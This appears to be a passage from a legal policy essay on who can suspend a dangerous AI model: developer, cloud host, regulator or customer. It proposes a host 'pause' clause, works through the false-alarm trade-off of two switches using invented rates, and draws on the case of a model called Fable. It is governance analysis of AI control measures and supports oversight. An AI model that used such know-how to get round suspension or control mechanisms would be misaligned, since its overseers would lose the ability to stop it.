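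Using two tests would answer this objection. Whoever sets the terms on which a model is available would have to give the instruction to suspend it, and whoever can physically stop a given copy would have to be ready to carry that instruction out. The GDPR does something similar with security, where Article 32 binds the processor directly because it holds the data. The objection therefore defeats a scheme that copies only the definition of a controller, but the written instructions, the duties passed down to subcontractors and the direct duty on suppliers survive it.

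### A host that acts on its own judgement

Article 28(10) treats a processor that decides the purposes and means for itself as a controller. If AWS had removed Fable from Bedrock on the Thursday before the order, it would have been deciding for itself whether to offer the model. Under a literal copy of that rule, AWS would have become a model controller and taken on all of a developer's duties, so a cautious host would leave the model running.

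The European Data Protection Board already suggests that contracts may let a processor suspend an instruction it thinks unlawful, and the ICO counted it in Advanced's favour that the company had isolated its systems. Stopping to prevent harm can therefore be part of a processor's job. An eighth term could say so:

8. Pause. If the host reasonably believes that the model presents an immediate danger to life or essential services, and the developer has not answered a warning within one hour, the host may suspend the model for up to 72 hours. It informs the regulator at once. A pause under this term does not make the host a model controller.

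Amazon and Google also train their own models, so they could use such a pause against a competitor. The 72-hour limit and the report to the regulator reduce that risk, and a host that paused a model in bad faith should pay for the damage.

Article 28(10) works well when a host refuses to stop. If a host keeps selling a model after a valid instruction to stop, it has begun to offer the model on its own account, so it should have a model controller's duties and penalties. That would close the gap the FRONTIER Act leaves when a host resists.

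### When each waits for the other

Advocate General Bobek worried that if joint control makes everybody responsible, nobody is. This worry applies strongly to emergencies. If Anthropic and AWS both have to stop a dangerous model, each may assume the other knows more or has already acted.

The pause term reduces this risk by giving the developer the first hour to act, after which the host may act. This requires someone to be on call at all hours. Anthropic said in June that it was setting up a team to monitor the main channels for reports of bypasses around the clock, which would give a host somewhere to send its warning. Where life is in danger, the law could go further and require the host to pause once the hour has passed.

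Neither version helps when both companies consider the danger small, as may have happened with Fable. Even if Amazon's warning had reached Anthropic within an hour and Anthropic had answered at once, Fable would have kept running under the contract. That would have been a failure if the weakness was dangerous enough, so the scheme would still need a regulator that can assess such reports quickly.

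### Two switches and false alarms

A second company with the power to suspend a model can also suspend it by mistake. If each of two companies wrongly suspends a model in 5% of years, independently of the other, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost double the rate for one company. But if each would miss a real emergency one time in five, again independently, both would miss it only 0.2² of the time, or 4%.

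The second switch raises the yearly chance of a false stop by 0.0475. If a real emergency occurs in one year out of a hundred, the switch lowers the yearly chance of a missed emergency by 0.01 × (0.20 − 0.04), or 0.0016. It is therefore worthwhile only if a missed emergency costs at least about 30 times as much as a false stop. For a disaster costing $1 billion, a false stop would have to cost less than about $34 million. These rates are invented, and deaths would weigh far more heavily than money, but the calculation shows that false alarms are not a trivial objection.

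The June suspension lasted more than 18 days and affected a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An error on that scale could easily cost more than $34 million. A host's pause would cost much less, because it would last at most three days and leave the model available on other clouds.

The two companies would not judge independently either, since both would probably rely on the same test results, as Amazon and Anthropic did. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the second switch adds fewer false stops but also catches fewer real emergencies. The second switch is most useful when the host has its own evidence, such as a pattern of attacks in its customers' traffic.

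### Hosts that work for the regulator

In the scheme above, the host carries out the developer's instructions, but Heim and colleagues propose making it an intermediary between the developer and the government that helps to check the developer. They compare this role to that of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and banks, which must look out for illegal payments.

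Cloud hosts would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify what customers report, and restrict customers who break the rules. Hosts already collect much of the necessary information for billing and maintenance. A host can probably distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference, and estimate how many operations each has used, from the number of chips a customer has rented, how long the customer has had them, their power use and the traffic between them. The host cannot verify the training data or the results of a safety test without access to the customer's code or data.

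Newer chips may offer a way around this through confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip can prove a chosen fact about a calculation without revealing the rest. This might one day let a host confirm which model a customer is running without seeing the weights, and so stop only that model. As of 2024, the technique was unproven for such uses.

The proposal helps most when a developer rents bare machines and does not want to stop, which is where the controller and processor scheme is weakest. It helps less with Bedrock, because Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they say the same tasks could help there. They also developed it around President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Even that order gave no explicit power to make a host stop a foreign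 customer from training a model that might later prove dangerous.

Heim and colleagues see a conflict of interest in the close ties between cloud companies and developers, naming Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. They recommend outside scrutiny, and perhaps licences for hosts, because such partners have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. Amazon warned about Fable despite its investment in Anthropic, which is one case against the fear of collusion. But Amazon also sells competing models, and a host with no such interest might have kept quiet.

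A host can hardly be loyal to both the developer and the regulator unless the law establishes which duty prevails. The scheme's warning term settles this for danger to life by having the host tell both. For smaller problems, a developer that expected its host to report everything might move to a less attentive host. Heim and colleagues foresee a similar problem between countries, arguing that rules in only one would push risky projects to places with less scrutiny.

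### What customers ask for

Some companies are already asking suppliers of AI products for the power to stop them, before any law requires it. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at Reed Smith, said they want this because they do not control the systems their businesses use. She described their reasoning as "I need to be able to make it stop." In the past a company could unplug its own server, but now the software runs on somebody else's. Large companies do not always know when a supplier has switched on an AI function, so a contract clause allowing them to stop it would be of little use without a list of where AI is running.

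Customers also want protection against losing a model they rely on. Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, advises them to ask how much notice a supplier must give before changing or withdrawing a model, whether they can keep the old version for a transition period, and whether they can export their data and leave. An insurer might reasonably want one clause to stop Fable if it starts rejecting valid claims and another to prevent Fable from being withdrawn without notice.

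The second clause would conflict with a four-hour suspension. To avoid this, a customer's contract could exempt emergency stops from the notice period, provided that the supplier tells customers as soon as it tells the hosts, gives a reason, and lets them leave without penalty if the stop lasts longer than, say, two weeks. June's suspension would have exceeded that limit. Customers would still need another model ready to keep processing claims.

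If the insurer uses its own switch by mistake, other customers are unaffected, so a false alarm matters far less than one that leads a host or developer to stop the model. The insurer's switch should therefore be the easiest to include in a contract. But it protects only against harm that the customer notices and wants to prevent. If a customer is using the model to plan an attack, the developer or the host has to cut off access.
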